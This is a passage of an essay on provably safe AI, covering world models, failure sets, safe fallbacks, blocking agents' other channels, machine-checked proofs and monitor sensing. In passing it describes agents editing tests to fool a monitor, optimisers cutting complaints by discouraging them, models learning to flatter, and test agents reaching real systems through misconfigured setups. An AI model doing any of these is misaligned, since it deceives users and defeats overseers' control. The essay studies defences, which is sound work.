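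*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models with a measurable abstraction error, the difference between the simplified model and the detailed one. A proven limit on that error could serve as the disturbance bound. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling people in a similar way, with a model that lists everything a person might do, rather than predicting what they will do, and a verifier that checks every case.

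Language models have run safely inside exact models that people supplied, as in the battery experiment by Zhou and colleagues. It is still unclear how far these exact models can extend.

One objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough for any proof. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. They first point out that the guarantee can include the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a plan of $n$ steps that the verifier has proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

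$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

This is honest but demanding. With $\epsilon=0.001$, the guarantee is 90% for 100 steps and only 37% for 1,000.

They also argue that an AI can only be very dangerous if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that sufficiently accurate models are possible. But an AI trying to cause harm needs predictions for only one plan that works, while a verifier needs a bound for every plan the AI might propose. The verifier's model must therefore cover much more, although it can be less precise.

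Their last reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world that could be wrong, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but writing them down doesn't make them more likely to be true.

### A failure set that can be written down

Some failures are easy to specify even for powerful AI. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a machine that nobody can log into without the right credentials and a DNA synthesiser that can't produce certain pathogens. For a software agent, a designer could forbid any change to a customer database.

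The rule "never give harmful advice" is much harder because it needs a very detailed world model: whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person and the world. A designer could instead forbid advice that the AI *believes* to be harmful, but nobody can reliably read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

Designers can use something measurable in place of harm, such as the number of complaints. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that the two may be correlated in ordinary use but stop being correlated once an AI optimises for the measure. An AI might reduce complaints by discouraging people from complaining. A drone's planner can also plan right up to the edge of its safe set, but an obstacle stays where it is, whereas a better optimiser is more likely to find the gaps in a flawed definition of harm.

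Bajcsy and Fisac limit the failure set to violations of critical needs, such as injury or financial ruin, and leave preferences to ordinary training. They list four sources for these needs: rules set by society, common sense, what a person tells the AI, and what the AI can infer from that person's behaviour. For example, when a user mentions an allergy, triggering it becomes part of the failure set.

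For common sense, they tried GPT-4, which identified a metal bowl in a microwave as a hazard. They also showed it a conversation in which a chatbot helps a child make popcorn in a covered bowl, and asked whether the child might have been harmed. GPT-4 answered that the bowl might not be microwave-safe, steam might blow off the cover, and four minutes might be too long.

Bajcsy and Fisac call this evidence anecdotal. It also shows how easily such a failure set can become too large, because the question was whether harm was *possible*, and some harm is possible in almost any cooking lesson. A stricter threshold would leave more real hazards out of the set, and the vision-language models that Tabbara and colleagues tested already missed many robot failures.

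Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a designer can often specify safety for a whole system without specifying it for the parts. For example, a rule against hitting pedestrians is easy to write, even though nobody can define exactly what it means to recognise one in an image. Similarly, an operator can protect a database without defining good code. This helps when the failure is a physical or digital event, but it helps less with advice, because the harm then occurs in a person's life, outside what the operator can measure.

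AI can also help write specifications by proposing rules and finding cases where two versions of a rule give different results. Zheng and colleagues insist that engineers then check the output for consistency and compare it with the system's observed behaviour, because a network that proposes a rule can't also be used to settle whether the rule is right. People still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and Ammann's programme funds research on how those affected could decide together.

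### A fallback that is always safe

A car can fall back on braking, but a software agent can't always stop safely. Suppose an agent moves customer records to a new system and deletes each old record before it writes the new one. If the filter stops it between the two steps, a record is lost. Database engineers avoid this with *transactions*, which either complete every step or undo them all. With such a mechanism, the agent always has a safe fallback.

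Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that nobody can simply switch off the controller of a moving car, so a trustworthy backup system must bring the car to a safe state. They would give the backup a smaller specification and weaker assumptions about its surroundings than the main system, so that it still works when the main system's world model is wrong.

Refusing or saying nothing, a chatbot's obvious fallback, doesn't help if a child has already put a metal bowl in the microwave. The chatbot needs to say "don't switch it on", and whether that works depends on the child. Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem holds for any fallback, but a weak fallback can recover from few situations, so the filter has to intervene early and often. If silence is the only fallback, the filter has to stop every conversation from reaching a point where someone needs a warning.

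They suggest training a better fallback by letting the AI play against the virtual opponent. The fallback would then be another unverified network, and safety would depend on the monitor's predictions of when the fallback succeeds. FaSTrack's tracking controller also comes from a game, but the computation that produces it also proves that it works against every permitted opponent.

Operators can shorten the time for which a guarantee must hold. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. At $\epsilon=0.001$, a period of 100 steps keeps the guarantee at 90%. Shutdown or safe mode limits the AI's future actions but doesn't undo past ones, such as sending an email.

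### No other channel to the world

The theorem of Wan and colleagues requires every command to pass through the filter. On a drone, an engineer can check this by tracing the wires to the motors. A software agent may have a network connection, stored passwords, files that other programs read, and people who act on what it writes. The filter has to control all of these channels.

Recent tests show how easily operators can lose this control. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its models had reached real systems through a misconfigured test setup. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its own incident in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) as one of several in which agents acted in ways their operators hadn't intended. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, and it tightened control over internet access, added monitoring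 during the tests and reconsidered their design before resuming most of them.

These measures reduce the risk, but they don't prove that no channel remains open. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs didn't cover. The proposed remedy is to extend the proofs to the hardware, using processors, memory and sensors that provably meet their specifications or reveal tampering. Until such hardware exists, the guarantee relies on the assumption that the chips work as described.

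### What machine-checked proofs can secure

The filter, the operating system and the network software must all work correctly to keep an agent enclosed. Until recently, verifying so much code took too much work for most projects. The small operating-system kernel seL4 alone took 20 person-years. Ammann recalls that in a DARPA programme, verified components that included seL4 withstood sustained attacks by a test team on real machines, one of them a crewed helicopter.

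Such proofs take far less effort with language models. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a joint project with the company Theorem. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 existing test programs exit normally, without a crash or a memory error, for every input under 64 megabytes. This result holds in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

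OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines, with some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 per instruction. The work also found hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

A library can satisfy the no-crash property and still return wrong answers. Proving more meaningful properties requires a specification of what the code should do. Claude used the published standard as the specification for the Linux kernel's zlib compression code, and proved that the code conforms to it. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved that the unmodified code behind the Signal messenger has properties such as forward secrecy, which protects old messages if someone later steals a key.

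The Signal proofs run to about 6.5 million lines, but people have to trust only about 26,000 of them, which contain the specifications and the model of the processor. A reviewer who read 100 lines an hour would need 260 hours for the trusted part and more than 30 working years for the rest. A small program called a proof kernel checks the rest.

This is a planner-independent guarantee for software. It holds even if the AI that writes the proof is careless or hostile, because a correct kernel accepts only valid proofs. For the same reason, repeated attempts don't make a false pass more likely, as they can with a statistical test. In the ARIA interview, Dalrymple adds that such a checker is harder for an AI to game than a set of tests, because a proof must cover every case.

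Sceptics can reply that software is the easy case, because a processor's manual defines what each instruction does and no such manual exists for people, markets or living cells. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that, even with a perfect model of physics, predicting whether a molecule is toxic would require facts about human cells that have to come from observation. Ammann adds that anyone who relies on a proof needs good reason to believe that it describes the version of the system that is actually running.

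Both sides can accept that verified code can restrict what an agent does but can't yet guarantee that every action it permits is harmless. For example, verified code can establish that an agent has no access to the mail server. If the agent is allowed to send an email, the code can check the address and the size, but no existing proof technique can establish that the recipient won't be harmed by believing the message. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the narrower results are worth having even if their most ambitious plans fail, and ARIA's present focus on cybersecurity fits that view.

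### Sensing that the AI does not shape

A drone's planner can't change what the position sensors measure except by moving the drone, but a software agent can often write to the same files that its monitor reads. If a monitor judges an agent's work by a test report, the agent can make the report look good by editing the tests. The remedy is to take measurements from a place the agent can't reach, such as a log kept by the operating system, and to keep the tests in storage it can't change.

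The separation is harder to achieve in a conversation. The filter that Bajcsy and Fisac outline reads the internal state $z$ of the language model it supervises. An encoder, the first part of the model, turns the conversation into $z$, and the second part chooses the answer. The guarantee holds for any second part, but it depends on trusting the encoder. Retraining the whole model changes what $z$ means, so developers then have to rebuild the filter and justify it again. The theorem of Wan and colleagues rules out this arrangement unless someone has verified the encoder, because the permitted set may not depend on unverified information from the planner.

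The guarantee also covers only what $z$ represents. It ensures that the AI never enters an internal state that it classifies as a possible failure. If the encoder fails to register an injury, the guarantee still holds even though a person has been hurt. Bajcsy and Fisac give the example of a chatbot that makes a racist remark and may not detect the effect on the user.

A separate encoder would remove the dependence on the supervised model. However, a smaller encoder might capture less of the conversation, in which case the filter would have to allow for more uncertainty, and an equally capable one would be another large, unverified network.

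Users are also part of a chatbot's sensing, since much of its information about its effects comes from what they say. Its answers influence what they believe and therefore what they report. Bajcsy and Fisac point to models that learn to flatter because users respond well to it. Someone given bad financial advice in a flattering tone may report being satisfied until they lose the money.

Some of the missing information never reaches the AI. A locksmith and a burglar can use the same words to ask how to open a lock. As with the robot and the glass door, a filter that receives only those words can't reliably help the locksmith and refuse the burglar. It needs either other evidence, such as a verified licence, or an answer that is acceptable in both cases.

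### What conservatism means here

A poor model makes a filter conservative because the set of possible outcomes grows at every step. Let $r_k$ be the largest possible gap between the model's prediction and the world after $k$ steps. Suppose each step multiplies the existing gap by up to $L$ and adds a new error of up to $\varepsilon$. Starting from no gap,

$$r_{k+1}=L\,r_k+\varepsilon,\qquad r_n=\varepsilon\,\frac{L^n-1}{L-1}.$$

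A good tracking controller keeps $L$ below 1 by steering the machine back towards the plan, so the gap never exceeds $\varepsilon/(1-L)$, however long the plan. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $L=0.5$, this limit is 0.02. An adviser can ask questions and clear up misunderstandings, but has no command certain to bring a person back to the predicted course, so $L$ may exceed 1. If $L$ is 1.5 and $\varepsilon$ is unchanged, the gap is 0.13 after 5 steps, 1.1 after 10 and 66 after 20. If a gap of 1 means that anything could have happened, the model rules out nothing from the tenth step on, and the filter can pass only actions that are safe whatever follows.

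The table compares two systems at opposite ends of this range, an agent that makes reversible edits to files and a chatbot that gives open-ended advice.

| Condition | Agent that edits a copy of some files | Open-ended advice to people |
|---|---|---|
| State and model | Contents of the files, exact rules for writing to them | Beliefs, health, money and relationships, only partly known |
| Failure set | Any change outside the copy | Serious harm to the person or others |
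| Fallback | Delete the copy | Warn, correct or stay silent, with an uncertain effect |
| Other channels | Verified software can block them | The advice is itself the channel |
| Sensing | The operating system records every write | Mostly the user's own reports |

For the file agent, a designer can prove safety in a few lines. Suppose the filter permits only writes to the copy and blocks network access and program execution. Every permitted edit leaves the original files unchanged, so the operator can still delete the copy. By induction, this holds after any number of edits, whatever the agent writes. The model of the files is exact, so $\varepsilon$ is zero and no margin is needed inside the copy.

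The agent must edit a copy of the files because changes to live files may not be reversible. If a running server reloads its settings every minute, a bad edit could make it send thousands of emails before anyone restores the old file. To keep the guarantee, the agent can't run its own code, install a package or publish its work. A designer can let it run code on an isolated machine, but the proof must then cover the isolation. The guarantee ends when a person accepts the edits, because the new code may contain a mistake. Huang and colleagues similarly distinguished reversible from irreversible actions for their lunar rover.

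When a chatbot gives advice, the result of the safety analysis depends almost entirely on what the designer assumes about people. Bajcsy and Fisac allow any assumption from "the person may do anything" to "the person won't knowingly do something harmful". The most cautious assumption is unworkable. A person who may do anything may come to harm whatever the chatbot says, and even if it says nothing, so no conversation counts as safe.

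Ammann suggests a specification that avoids this by requiring a system to limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. Silence then always passes, since it is the same as doing nothing. But if the filter still has to consider every possible reaction, little else passes. Someone might misunderstand a dose, ignore a warning or apply advice meant for a different illness. The filter would therefore block most medical advice, even though many people would be worse off without it.

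Less cautious assumptions about the user let the chatbot give more advice, but the designer needs evidence for them. "Use a microwave-safe bowl" is safe advice if the child knows which bowls are microwave-safe. If the designer can't assume that, the chatbot has to ask first and allow for a wrong answer. Simulated users can't cover all the possibilities, because if a person can respond in 20 relevantly different ways at each of 10 turns, there are about $10^{13}$ possible conversations, and 10,000 simulations cover about a billionth of them.

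A developer could instead use conformal prediction to derive a statistical limit from recorded conversations. But a limit of one serious harm in a million conversations would need about a million recordings, and someone would have to find out what happened to each person afterwards. The developer would also have to repeat this work for each new model.

A developer can reduce the problem by restricting the model to answers that experts have approved, much as the drone of Nath and colleagues could follow only certified plans. The model then can't generate a dangerous sentence of its own, but it can still select an answer that is wrong for the person asking, and the list will contain no answer to most questions.
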